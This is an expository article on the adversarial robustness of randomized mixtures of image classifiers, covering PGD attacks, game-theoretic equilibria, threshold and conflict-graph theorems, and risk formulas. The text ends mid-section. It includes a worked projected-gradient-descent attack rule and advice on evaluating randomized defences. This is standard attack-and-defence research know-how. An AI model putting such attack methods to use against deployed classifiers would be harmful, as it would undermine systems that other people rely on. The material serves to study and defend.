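# Adversarial robustness of randomized mixtures of neural networks, and why it is hard to certify

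## What is a randomized mixture, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label when someone deliberately makes small changes to its input. A neural network that labels ordinary photographs correctly will often mislabel them after changes too slight for a person to notice. For more than a decade, researchers have proposed defences and often broken them. A randomized mixture, which many papers call a randomized ensemble, is one such defence. It draws one of several classifiers at random for each prediction, in the hope that no single small change to the input fools them all.

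Whether that hope is reasonable depends on what "robust" means for a system that can give different outputs for the same input. Most of the definition carries over from ordinary classifiers, so it is easiest to start there.

### Attacks on a single classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, and the alteration is called a perturbation. Ideally, the attacker would be allowed exactly those perturbations that people cannot see, but nobody has a workable description of that set. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, describe the usual workaround, which is to limit the size of the perturbation so that people cannot see it.

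The cap is called the perturbation budget, ε, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring a perturbation's size. In the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the size is the largest change to any single number in the input, so the attacker can change every number, but none by more than ε. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate most of the perturbation in a few pixels.

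Much of the experimental work on mixtures uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The usual budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm, about 0.031 on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Since image files store colour in 256 levels, an attacker may raise or lower each value by at most eight levels.

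The literature on mixtures mostly assumes a white-box attacker. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) describes this attacker as having full knowledge of the architecture and any preprocessing, access to the gradients, and unlimited queries. The argument for this harsh assumption is that a defence that works only while its parameters are secret will fail if they leak.

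The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network moves away from the correct label; the usual choice is the cross-entropy. The attack starts from a random perturbation inside the budget and computes the gradient g of the loss, which gives, for each of the 3,072 numbers, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. It moves every number a fixed step s in that direction, then cuts back any change that has overshot the budget. (Despite the name, the attack climbs.) For the maximum norm, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, write one round in essentially this form:

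δ ← clip(δ + s · sign(g), −ε, ε)

Here δ is the perturbation, and "clip" resets any entry above ε to ε and any below −ε to −ε. The attacker repeats the round many times and submits the result. Pinot and colleagues ran 100 rounds with steps of 2/255 against an undefended CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy fell from 88% to zero.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and trains it on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the same experiments, a network trained this way kept 42% accuracy under attack, but accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 88% to 83%. Results have improved a great deal since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the 98 robust models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for this budget. The most robust of them reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack,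 a standard suite of four attacks. It is still less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.5%.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed on images where the first one failed. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) points out that adversarial training has the same weakness, since it protects against the kinds of attack that the developer tried during training but gives no direct guarantee against a new kind.

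Gnecco Heredia, Negrevergne and Chevaleyre (2025) note in *Lattice Climber Attack* that the RobustBench leaderboard screens out defences that use randomness at prediction time, including mixtures, because such defences often "only make gradient-based attacks harder but do not substantially improve robustness". Measuring a mixture's robustness therefore requires care in both defining robustness and choosing the attack.

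### The mixture and its near relations

Pinot and colleagues, who brought mixtures into this field, defined a mixture as m deterministic classifiers h_1 to h_m, the members, together with m probabilities q_1 to q_m, the weights, which add up to 1. For each input x, the mixture draws an index i with probability q_i and outputs h_i(x). The same image submitted twice may therefore get two different labels.

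The weights are the same for every input, so the draw is independent of x. Dbouk and Shanbhag call this independence crucial because no attacker can tamper with the choice of member.

An averaged ensemble may contain the very same networks and still be a different classifier. It runs all of them, adds up the scores that they give to each class, and outputs the class with the highest total, so its answer to a given input never varies. Suppose that members with 60% of the weight label an image correctly and the others all agree on one wrong label. A weighted vote gets this image right every time, whereas the mixture gets it right 60% of the time. Pinot and colleagues make the same observation about voting in general: once a majority agrees, the other votes count for nothing, while in a mixture each member always contributes according to its weight. (Averaging scores is slightly different from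 voting, because one very confident member can outweigh several hesitant ones.)

A mixture also takes less computation than an averaged ensemble, because it runs only one member for each prediction instead of all of them. In *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) compared the two using four copies of ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network. The averaged ensemble needed 4.4 billion arithmetic operations per image and the mixture needed 1.1 billion, though both had to keep all four networks in memory. This reduction in computation is a large part of the practical appeal of mixtures, apart from any gain in robustness.

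Randomized mixtures are different from mixture-of-experts networks, which also contain several sub-networks but use a trained component, called the router, to select or blend them based on the input. Researchers have tried mixture-of-experts networks as defences, recently in *Divided We Fall* (2025). An attacker can also target the router, because perturbing the input can change the routing. In a randomized mixture, the perturbation does not affect which network is drawn.

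Noise injection is more closely related to randomized mixtures. The defender adds random noise to the input or to the network's parameters before each prediction. Each value of the noise gives a slightly different classifier, so, as Pinot and colleagues note, a classifier with noise is in effect a mixture with infinitely many members. We can compute the exact error probability of a small mixture at an input by running every member and adding up the weights of those that misclassify it, but with noise we can usually only estimate this probability from samples.

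*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to evaluating defences, warns that random predictions make the attacker's gradients random too. It recommends building each perturbation against many draws at once, and also checking that the attack succeeds when the draw is held fixed. If the attack fails even then, it is probably broken. This check is easy for a mixture, because fixing the draw leaves one ordinary network.

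Randomized smoothing, the best-known method based on noise, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, which makes it possible to prove robustness guarantees. The randomness mostly serves to estimate an answer that would be the same every time with enough copies. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made the method deterministic by reusing the same noise for every prediction. Under PGD, the random and deterministic versions reached the same robust accuracy at around five copies. A mixture, by contrast, draws one network at random and uses its prediction without a vote.

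### The worst case before the draw

Consider now an input x′ whose true label is y. Some members label it correctly and some do not, and the probability that the mixture errs is simply the total weight of the members that get it wrong:

error(x′, y) = q_1 · 1[h_1(x′) ≠ y] + … + q_m · 1[h_m(x′) ≠ y]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A single network's error at an input is either 0 or 1, but the error of a mixture of m networks can take up to 2^m values from 0 to 1, one for each set of members that might be wrong.

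The attacker wants to make this error as large as the budget allows. Adversarial risk is the average, over the data, of the largest value that the attacker can reach:

R(q) = average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error(x + δ, y) ]

Robust accuracy is 1 − R(q). The adversarial risk R_i of member i is defined the same way as R(q), but with h_i alone in place of the mixture. The maximum is then 0 or 1 at each data point, so R_i is the fraction of data points that some allowed perturbation makes h_i misclassify.

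For a given data point, each member of the mixture has what Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call a vulnerability region, the set of allowed perturbed inputs that the member misclassifies. A region may be empty, and different members' regions may overlap. The attacker looks for the allowed input that maximizes the total weight of the members that misclassify it.

Adversarial risk is never lower than the ordinary error rate, because leaving the input unchanged is one of the allowed perturbations. A risk of zero also requires images of different classes to lie at least 2ε apart, because the true label stays the same under every allowed perturbation. If two such images are closer than that, the same altered image could have come from either one, and no classifier, randomized or not, can be correct in both cases.

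The formula also assumes that the attacker, who knows every member and every weight, chooses a perturbation before the mixture draws a member. The maximum is outside the sum because the same δ must apply to every possible draw. In the white-box setting of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023), the attacker's only limitation is that it can neither see nor manipulate the randomness.

Suppose the order were the other way round. An attacker who saw the draw would face a single known network and could pick the best perturbation against that one. With probability q_i the network is h_i, against which the attacker succeeds on a fraction R_i of the data. The overall error is then the weighted average of the members' risks, and this is never smaller than R(q):

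R(q) ≤ q_1 · R_1 + … + q_m · R_m

The proof starts with a single data point, where a member is vulnerable if some allowed perturbation fools it. Every member that a given perturbation fools is therefore vulnerable, so the total weight of the members it fools is at most the total weight of the vulnerable members. This holds for the worst perturbation too, and averaging over the data gives the inequality. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove it for infinite mixtures, and show that the difference between the two sides at each data point equals the total weight of the vulnerable members minus the greatest total weight of members that any one perturbation fools. If a single perturbation fools every vulnerable member, the difference is zero, and the defender gains nothing by keeping the draw secret.

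Any advantage a mixture has over its average member comes from drawing a member after the attacker has chosen an input, in a way the attacker cannot predict. A defender who draws one member at installation and keeps it has deployed an ordinary network, and a white-box attacker will treat it as one. Using a random number generator with predictable output has much the same effect.

The inequality only bounds the mixture's risk by the weighted average of its members' risks, and a defender could instead deploy the best member alone. For example, if two equally weighted members have risks of 0.40 and 0.60, their average is 0.50. A mixture with a risk of 0.45 satisfies the inequality, but the first member alone has a lower risk. The game-theoretic case for randomizing therefore has to show that a mixture can have a lower risk than its best member.

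### An example with three members

Suppose a mixture has three members with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and all three classify an unaltered image correctly. Within the budget, perturbation A fools only member 1, and perturbation B fools only members 2 and 3. No other perturbation within the budget fools members with a larger total weight than B does.

| What the attacker does | Members fooled | Probability of error |
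|---|---|---|
| Submits A | 1 | 0.40 |
| Submits B | 2 and 3 | 0.60 |
| Sees the draw, then submits A or B | whichever member came up | 1.00 |

The worst case is B, with error 0.60, even though member 1 has the largest weight, because the error is the total weight of all the members that a perturbation fools. An attack that targeted only the heaviest member would find A, and an evaluator relying on it would report 60% accuracy on this image when the correct figure is 40%. An attacker who knew which member had been drawn would always succeed here, because each member has a perturbation that fools it.

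R(q) is the average worst-case error over a test set, which in this toy example has four images, with this one first. Only member 3 is vulnerable at the second image, one perturbation fools all three members at the third, and nothing fools any of them at the fourth. The worst-case errors are 0.60, 0.25, 1 and 0, so R(q) is 0.4625. Members 1 and 2 are each vulnerable at two of the four images and member 3 at three, so their risks are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, with a weighted average of 0.5625. The mixture's risk is 0.10 lower than that average. The difference comes entirely from the first image, where the members' average error is 1 and the mixture's is 0.60, a gap of 0.40 that is averaged over four images. In this example the mixture's risk is also slightly lower than its best member's.

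Some papers on random ensembles define robustness differently. Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, draw a random subset of classifiers for each query and assume a black-box attacker, who sees only the returned labels. They measure robustness by the number of queries the attacker needs to find a successful adversarial input. A mixture could do well on that measure and still have a high R(q), since a white-box attacker can compute the perturbation without sending any queries.

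### What an expected error hides

R(q) is an average over draws as well as over data, so two systems with the same R(q) can behave very differently. For example, a deterministic classifier that an attacker can always fool on half of the images and never on the other half has an adversarial risk of 0.50. So does a mixture for which the attacker's best perturbation of each image succeeds half the time.

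The difference appears when the attacker can try again. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who keeps submitting the same altered input and needs only one success. If the randomized classifier answers correctly with probability p each time, and the draws are independent, it survives N tries with probability p^N. For p = 0.5 and five tries this is 1/32, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability of about 97%, on any image. The deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so the attacker still succeeds on only 50% of images, regardless of the number of tries.

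They tested the effect on randomized smoothing with CIFAR-10, classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouping the results into votes. Robust accuracy fell as the number of tries grew when each prediction used fresh noise. It stayed flat when every prediction used the same noise, and was higher throughout, even with 100 copies per vote, as in the original method. From the arithmetic, I expect this effect to hurt mixtures more than smoothing, because a vote over 100 copies usually gives the same result from one prediction to the next, while a single draw from three members is less consistent.

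Gnecco Heredia and colleagues discuss this kind of attacker but still use the expected error, as a measure of long-run average performance. That measure suits a system that makes thousands of decisions, where each mistake does about the same harm. It understates the risk when an attacker can easily try many times and needs only one success, as with a malicious file that has to pass a filter only once.

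A defender could try to counter repeated attempts by drawing one member for each user and keeping it for the whole session. Resubmitting the same perturbation then no longer helps, but the attacker can try different ones. In the three-member example, the attacker submits A and, if that fails, B. One of the two is certain to work.

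## Why would drawing a classifier at random help at all?

In the game of matching pennies, two players each hide a coin showing heads or tails and then reveal it. One player wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. A player whose choices are predictable loses every round, but a player who tosses the coin wins half the time, whatever the opponent does.

A mixture can force an attacker to choose a perturbation before knowing which classifier will be drawn. Suppose two members both label a data point correctly. One allowed perturbation fools member 1, another fools member 2, and none fools both. The point is then called separately vulnerable, because the two vulnerability regions do not overlap. If the defender deploys either member alone, the risk at this point is 1, because a white-box attacker picks the perturbation that fools that member. Against an even mixture, the chosen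 perturbation works half the time, so the risk is 1/2. If the weights are uneven, the attacker targets the heavier member and the risk equals that member's weight.

How much a mixture gains depends on how the vulnerability regions overlap, and Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) give an example at each extreme. In the first, the members are infinitely many linear classifiers whose boundaries are tangent to the attacker's ε-ball, each at a different point. Each member can be fooled by exactly one perturbation, so each has a risk of 1. But any given perturbation fools only one member, so a mixture spread over all directions has a risk of zero. In the second example, the boundaries are parallel. A perturbation that crosses the farthest boundary within reach also crosses the nearer ones, so it fools every vulnerable member at once and mixing doesn't help.

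### Beating the best member

Recall that a mixture's risk falls below the weighted average of its members' risks at any data point where no single perturbation fools every vulnerable member. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues call the size of this difference the matching penny gap, and for the even mixture above it is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. To beat the best member, the gap has to make up for all the draws that go to worse members:

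average gap > (q_1 · R_1 + … + q_m · R_m) − (smallest R_i)

They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. If the members are equally robust, the right-hand side is zero and any share of separately vulnerable points is enough. If two equally weighted members have risks of 0.40 and 0.60, the average gap has to exceed 0.10, so more than 20% of the data must be separately vulnerable.

Their example has four points in the plane, and each classifier is a straight line. One point carries half of the data and belongs to one class, while the other three carry a sixth each and belong to the other class. The lowest adversarial risk a single line can achieve is 1/3, and two different lines achieve it. An even mixture of those two lines has a risk of 1/4. The improvement of 1/12 comes from a single separately vulnerable point, and equals its share of the data (1/6) times its gap (1/2).

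So a mixture can beat every classifier in the set its members come from. Whether it can also beat deterministic classifiers outside that set is a harder question, and the published answers appear to conflict.

### A game in which attacks cost something

Pinot and colleagues modelled the question as a zero-sum game in which the defender chooses a classifier, the attacker chooses a perturbation for every labelled input, and the attacker's gain is the defender's error rate. A pure strategy is a single choice made without randomness. A pure Nash equilibrium is a pair of pure strategies such that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Some games, such as matching pennies, have no pure equilibrium. If the game between defender and attacker has one, randomizing doesn't help the defender, because no classifier does better than the equilibrium classifier against the equilibrium attack,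 and so no mixture of classifiers does either.

The game between classifier and attacker can have an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes. Pinot and colleagues consider two classes whose inputs follow two bell curves on a line, with the decision boundary halfway between them. The attacker shifts both curves towards the boundary by the full budget, moving even the points that are already misclassified or too far from the boundary to cross it. The best boundary stays where it was, so neither player has a reason to change strategy.

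They regard this attacker as unrealistic, because it perturbs inputs even when doing so is useless. They therefore subtract a penalty from the attacker's gain: a weight λ between 0 and 1, multiplied either by the share of inputs that the attacker moves or by the average distance moved. With either penalty, they prove, no pure equilibrium exists. The argument for the penalty on the share of inputs runs as follows:

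1. Take any classifier with two labels, positive and negative, and consider the strip of inputs that it labels positive and that lie within ε of its boundary.
2. The best attack moves every positive point in the strip across the boundary, since each of these moves causes an error and is worth its cost.
3. Negative points in the strip are already misclassified, so the attacker saves the cost and leaves them alone.
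4. After the attack, the strip contains negative points but no positive ones. The defender would do better to label it negative, so the original classifier was not the best response.

Step 3 fails without the penalty, because the attacker can then move the negative points too and restore the balance. Step 4 also requires negative points in the strip, so Pinot and colleagues assume that both classes occur everywhere in the input space.

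One consequence for adversarial training is that once the developer has trained a classifier against the current best attack on it, a different attack will do better.

Their second theorem gives the defender something to do about it. Start with any classifier h_1, and let h_2 be the best response to the best attack on h_1. In the proof, h_2 is a copy of h_1 with the labels in the strip reversed. For the penalty on the share of inputs, the mixture of the two has a strictly lower penalized risk than h_1 whenever the weight of h_1 satisfies

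max(λ, 1 − λ) < q_1 < 1

A small example of theirs, which counts successful attacks on two sets of points, shows the trade-off. Against the original classifier, 8 attacks succeed. Adversarial training prevents five of them but makes four new ones possible, which leaves 7. An even mixture makes six of the old attacks succeed only half the time and creates three new ones that also succeed half the time, for an average of 8 − 3 + 1.5 = 6.5. (Pinot and colleagues also built a training method on this construction, boosted adversarial training.)

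The theorem allows a smaller range of weights as the penalty λ shrinks. For λ = 0.1, h_1 must have more than 90% of the weight, and as λ goes to zero the range closes. The theorem needs this restriction because mixing exposes some positive points that used to be safe. The attacker can now push them into the strip, where h_2 misclassifies them, but this succeeds only with probability q_2 = 1 − q_1. Keeping q_2 below λ makes the penalty larger than the expected gain, so the attacker leaves these points where they are.

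If we set λ to zero in the same calculation, the attacker takes those points too. The change in risk becomes

R(q) − R_1 = q_2 · (share of newly exposed points − share of newly protected points)

where the newly protected points are the negative ones that the attacker used to push into the strip with certain success. The difference can have either sign. For two symmetrical bell curves with peaks more than 2ε from the boundary, the exposed points outnumber the protected ones, and this mixture is less robust than h_1 alone. The theorem therefore does not establish that a mixture lowers R(q), the ordinary adversarial risk, in which attacks are free.

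Pinot and colleagues also restrict the attacker to one fixed perturbation per data point, because they knew of no efficient randomized attack. This restriction does not weaken an attacker who already knows the mixture, because choosing at random among several perturbations cannot succeed more often on average than always using the best one. But it matters for equilibria, because a defender can exploit a predictable attacker.

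### When both sides randomize

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) studies the case in which both players may randomize. It starts with three points on a line. Half of the data is blue and sits at 0, and the other half is red and split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels points to the left of −1/2 red and all others blue, and the other labels points to the right of 1/2 red and all others blue.

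Each classifier alone has an adversarial risk of 1, since the attacker can push the blue point into the red zone and any red point to 0. With an even mixture, the attacker still always succeeds on the red points, because both classifiers output "blue" at 0. But fooling each classifier on the blue point takes a different push, so the attacker has to guess which classifier will be drawn. The risk falls to 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 3/4.

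If the attacker always pushes the blue point to the right, a defender who knows this can reduce the error to 1/2 by using only the left-hand classifier. If the attacker instead tosses a coin to choose the direction, the error is 3/4 whichever of the two classifiers the defender uses. When both players toss a coin, neither can improve by changing strategy alone, so this is a mixed Nash equilibrium.

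Meunier and colleagues prove that the game between defender and attacker has no duality gap. The lowest error that the defender can guarantee by choosing a probability distribution over a set of classifiers before the attacker responds equals the highest error that the attacker can guarantee by committing to a random attack first. The game therefore has approximate equilibria to any desired accuracy, and an exact one if the set of classifiers is finite.

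The proof uses a standard minimax theorem, which applies because the expected error is linear in the probability distribution each player chooses, and the attacker's options form a convex, compact set. The result holds without a penalty on the attacker, for any number of classes, and for neural networks with continuous activation functions.

The best randomized strategy is not always better than the best deterministic one. For example, if two classes lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearer class has an adversarial risk of zero. Meunier and colleagues left open exactly when randomization is needed.

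### Learning the mixture

If the members are fixed, the adversarial risk is a convex function of the weights, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Meunier and colleagues start with equal weights and repeat three steps. They find the best attack on the current mixture, measure each member's loss on the attacked data, and shift weight away from the members with higher losses, keeping the weights non-negative with a sum of 1. After T rounds, the best weights found have a risk within

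2δ + 2M · √m / √T

of the optimum, where M is the largest possible loss and δ is the allowed inaccuracy in computing the attack. For error rates, M is 1, so with four members and 10,000 rounds the second term is 0.04.

Finding the best perturbation against a mixture is NP-hard in general. Their second algorithm avoids this by replacing the maximum over perturbations with a smooth approximation computed from sampled ones. A parameter α sets the amount of smoothing, and the approximation approaches the true maximum as α goes to zero. However, the bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^(M/α), where M is the largest possible loss. Their image experiments used α = 0.001, so for a loss of at most 1 the factor is e^1000 and the bound guarantees nothing.

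The first test used artificial data in the plane and ten random linear classifiers. The optimal mixture had a strictly lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2. This result is fairly trustworthy because the attack was close to exhaustive, with 1,000 random perturbations tried for each point.

On CIFAR-10 they had to train the members too. Their procedure attacks the current mixture, updates one randomly chosen member on the resulting images, and occasionally adjusts the mixture weights. They trained mixtures of up to four ResNet-18 networks, with 200 passes through the data per network, and attacked them with perturbations of up to 8/255, using 100 steps and five restarts.

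The mixtures beat a single adversarially trained network by more than one percentage point of robust accuracy and lost no more accuracy on clean images. Training a two-member mixture took about four times as long as standard adversarial training, and training a four-member mixture took about twelve times as long.

This is weak evidence for mixtures. Each score is the better of two runs, and the attack followed the weighted average of the members' losses, so a better-suited attack could easily erase such a small margin. The choice of attack also affected the results of a further experiment with five members. Under a 20-step attack, the mixture was most robust at the end of training. Under the 100-step attack, its robust accuracy was 47.6% about halfway through training and 45.3% at the end.

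### With two classes, a vote does at least as well

In the three-point example, a defender could also ignore the input and answer "blue" every time. No attacker can change that answer, so the adversarial risk is the share of red points, 1/2, which is lower than the mixture's 3/4.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that, in general, for any randomized classifier on a problem with two classes, some deterministic classifier has an equal or lower adversarial risk. The deterministic classifier answers "red" at a given input whenever the mixture's probability of answering "red" there exceeds a fixed threshold.

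With two equally weighted members, there are only two such rules to consider. The "either" rule answers "red" if at least one member does, and the "both" rule requires the two to agree. Consider a red data point at which both members are correct before the attack:

- If no perturbation fools either member, both rules are safe and the mixture's error is 0.
- If the point is separately vulnerable, the attacker defeats the "both" rule but not the "either" rule, and the mixture's error is 1/2.
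- If one perturbation fools both members, both rules fail and the mixture's error is 1.

In every case the mixture's error is the average of the errors of the two rules. The same holds if only one member is vulnerable, and for blue points the two rules swap roles. Averaging over the data gives

R(q) = 1/2 · R_either + 1/2 · R_both

and the smaller of two numbers is never above their average. In the three-point example, the "either" rule has a risk of 1. The "both" rule never answers "red", because the two red zones do not overlap, and has a risk of 1/2. Their average is 3/4, as it should be.

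For larger mixtures, R(q) is the average risk over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Each threshold gives a rule that is a weighted vote of the members, and a mixture of m members has at most 2^m distinct rules, or m if the weights are equal. So with two classes, a mixture never beats the best weighted vote of its members. Its remaining advantage is that it takes less computation.

The same theorem covers classifiers that add noise to their input. Their deterministic replacement is a form of randomized smoothing with an adjustable threshold. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) also gives a general method for removing the randomness from noise-based classifiers while keeping their performance.

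These results explain why mixing straight lines helped in the four-point example. The region that two linear classifiers both label "red" is usually a wedge, which no single straight line can produce. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that if a set of two-class classifiers already contains all such combinations (its "red" regions are closed under union and intersection), mixing its members gains nothing.

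Pinot and colleagues also studied two classes, and they proved that a mixture can improve on any deterministic classifier. The two theorems are compatible because of the penalty on attacks. Suppose the penalty for attacking a separately vulnerable red point is 0.2. The attacker nets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 against an even mixture. The attacker nets 0.8 against the "both" rule and nothing against the "either" rule, for an average of 0.4. The mixture now does better than the average of the two rules, so the proof no longer works. When attacks are penalized, a mixture can deter an attack by making it succeed only some of the time.

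### With three or more classes, randomness can be necessary

The threshold argument requires exactly two labels, because with more, a mixture's output is no longer a single probability to which a threshold can be applied. In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022) gave a three-class example in which randomizing beats every deterministic classifier, however complex.

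In a simple example, three equally likely data points, one from each class, lie at the corners of a triangle. The attack budget ε is large enough that the ε-balls around any two points overlap, but small enough that no input lies in all three. To protect point 1, a deterministic classifier must assign class 1 to every input in the ball around point 1, including the overlaps with the other two balls. An attacker can then move point 2 or point 3 into an overlap, where it is misclassified. At most one of the three points can be safe, so the adversarial risk is at least 2/3.

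Two members are enough to do better. Both give the correct label where a ball does not overlap another, and in the overlaps they answer as follows:

| Where the input lies | Member A's answer | Member B's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balls 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Balls 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Balls 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 |

Each member alone has a risk of 1, because the attacker can make it misclassify any of the three points. For example, moving point 1 towards point 3 fools member A, and moving it towards point 2 fools member B. No single move of any point fools both members, so the even mixture has a risk of 1/2.

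*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies which data sets behave like this. It compares the lowest risk of any randomized classifier with the lowest risk of any deterministic one, for data consisting of finitely many points. Two points are in conflict if they belong to different classes and lie within 2ε of each other, so that the balls of radius ε around them overlap. The analysis builds on *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which records the overlaps in a "conflict hypergraph" and finds the optimal risk by linear programming.

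A deterministic classifier protects a set of points, no two of which can be in conflict. A randomized classifier can instead give each point a probability of being labelled correctly, provided only that wherever several balls from different classes share an input, the probabilities of those points add up to at most 1. Take five points of five different classes in a ring, each in conflict only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of them, for a risk of 3/5, while a randomized one can give each point a probability of 1/2, which lowers the risk to 1/2.

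The triangle and the ring illustrate the two kinds of structure that matter. Randomizing can help only if the data contains at least one of these:

- a group of points that are all in conflict with one another but whose balls have no input in common, like the triangle;
- a ring of conflicts with an odd number of points, at least five, and no conflicts across the ring, or the mirror image of such a ring, in which conflicts and non-conflicts trade places.

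With two classes, every ring of conflicts alternates between them and so has an even length. This rules out both the triangle structure and odd rings, in agreement with the threshold theorem. In the maximum norm, which most image experiments use, the balls are cubes. If every two cubes in a set overlap, they all share a point, so the triangle structure cannot occur, although odd rings still can.

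The advantage can be large. If K classes have one point each, placed at distance 1 from the origin along K perpendicular axes, and ε is 1/√2 in the Euclidean norm, the best randomized classifier has a risk at least 1/2 − 1/K lower than the best deterministic one, or 0.4 lower for ten classes. Other constructions have advantages approaching 1/2 in the maximum norm as well. But these data sets were designed for the purpose, and the structural conditions are necessary for an advantage but don't guarantee one. Deciding whether the advantage on a given data set reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

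### Which assumptions decide the matter

The theorems differ mainly in what the defender may choose from and what an attack costs.

| Result | Classes | Deterministic classifiers allowed | Does mixing lower the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Two | Any with a continuous score | Yes, if attacks carry a penalty |
| Meunier and colleagues | Any number | Any given set | Not necessarily, but a near-optimal randomized strategy exists |
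| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) | Any number | Only the set that supplies the members | Yes, if the average gap is large enough |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2023) | Two | Weighted votes of the members as well | No |
| Gnecco Heredia and colleagues (2025) | Three or more | All | Only for some patterns of conflict |

For image classifiers, I think the restriction to a limited set of classifiers matters most. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, two images are in conflict only if they belong to different classes and no colour value differs by more than 16 levels out of 256. Such pairs should be rare, since the two images would look nearly the same but have different labels. If a data set has no such pairs, some deterministic classifier has zero adversarial risk on it, and no mixture can improve on that.

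Nobody knows how to train such a classifier, and the networks people can train have far higher risks. A mixture of these networks can still be more robust than any one of them if they are about equally robust and enough data points are separately vulnerable.

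## How much more robust than its members can a mixture be?

For two members, the gain depends on three numbers: the members' adversarial risks and the share of data points that are separately vulnerable. With more members, the gain depends on more patterns of overlap, but the members' risks still set a lower and an upper limit on the mixture's risk. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved both results in 2023 by first replacing the infinitely many perturbations available to an attacker with a finite list.

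### Perturbations as strings of zeros and ones

At a given data point, any allowed perturbation fools some members and not others. We can therefore describe it by a vector u with one entry per member, where u_i is 1 if the perturbation fools member i and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the mixture errs is then

u · q = u_1 · q_1 + … + u_m · q_m

In the earlier example with three members, perturbation A has the vector (1, 0, 0), perturbation B has (0, 1, 1), and leaving the image unchanged gives (0, 0, 0). Perturbations with the same vector cause the same error, whatever the weights, so the attacker only has to choose from the set U of vectors that occur at the data point. U has at most 2^m elements, and the worst-case error is the largest value of u · q over U.

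Many of these vectors are redundant. If one perturbation fools members 2 and 3, the attacker gains nothing from another that fools only member 2. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues use the same encoding in *Lattice Climber Attack*, but write each vector as the set of fooled members and order the sets by inclusion. At least one optimal attack fools a set that no allowed perturbation can enlarge.

The encoding works for any members, including deep networks. The allowed perturbations can form any closed and bounded set, so the results below also cover attackers who, for example, paste a sticker over part of an image. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) contains a similar reduction for an attacker who randomizes, showing that an optimal random attack needs to mix only a bounded number of deterministic ones.

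### Why the risk is convex in the weights

The set U depends on the members and the data point but not on the weights q. For a fixed u, the error u · q is linear in q, so its maximum over U is convex and piecewise linear. Averaging over the data preserves both properties.

There are only finitely many possible sets U, so we can group the data points by the set they have. Call each possible set a configuration, and let p_k be the share of the data with configuration U_k. Then

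R(q) = sum over k of [ p_k · max over u in U_k of (u · q) ]

For the four test images in the earlier example, this gives

R(q) = 1/4 · max(q_1, q_2 + q_3) + 1/4 · q_3 + 1/4

The three terms come from the first three images, and the fourth adds nothing because no perturbation fools any member on that image. With weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the formula gives 0.4625, as before.

The previous section used this convexity to learn the weights. R(q) is also piecewise linear, so at least one of the best choices of weights is at a corner of one of its linear pieces. With two or three members, there are few enough possible corners to list without looking at the data.

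### Two members

Once we drop the redundant vectors, two members have only five configurations:

| What the attacker can do at the data point | Vectors | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| Fool either member, but not both at once | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | the larger of q_1 and q_2 |
| Fool both at once | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Fool only member 1 | (1, 0) | q_1 |
| Fool only member 2 | (0, 1) | q_2 |
| Fool neither | (0, 0) | 0 |

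The top row describes the separately vulnerable points. Let D be their share of the data. In the other four rows, the mixture's error equals the weighted average of its members' errors under attack. In the top row that average is 1, while the mixture's error is lower by the smaller of the two weights. Averaging over the data gives

R(q) = q_1 · R_1 + q_2 · R_2 − D · min(q_1, q_2)

Suppose the defender starts with all the weight on member 2 and gradually shifts it to member 1. Until q_1 reaches 1/2, the risk changes at the rate R_1 − R_2 − D. After that, the rate is R_1 − R_2 + D. If D exceeds the gap between R_1 and R_2, the risk falls up to the halfway point and then rises, so even weights are the unique optimum. The risk there is

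R(1/2, 1/2) = (R_1 + R_2 − D) / 2

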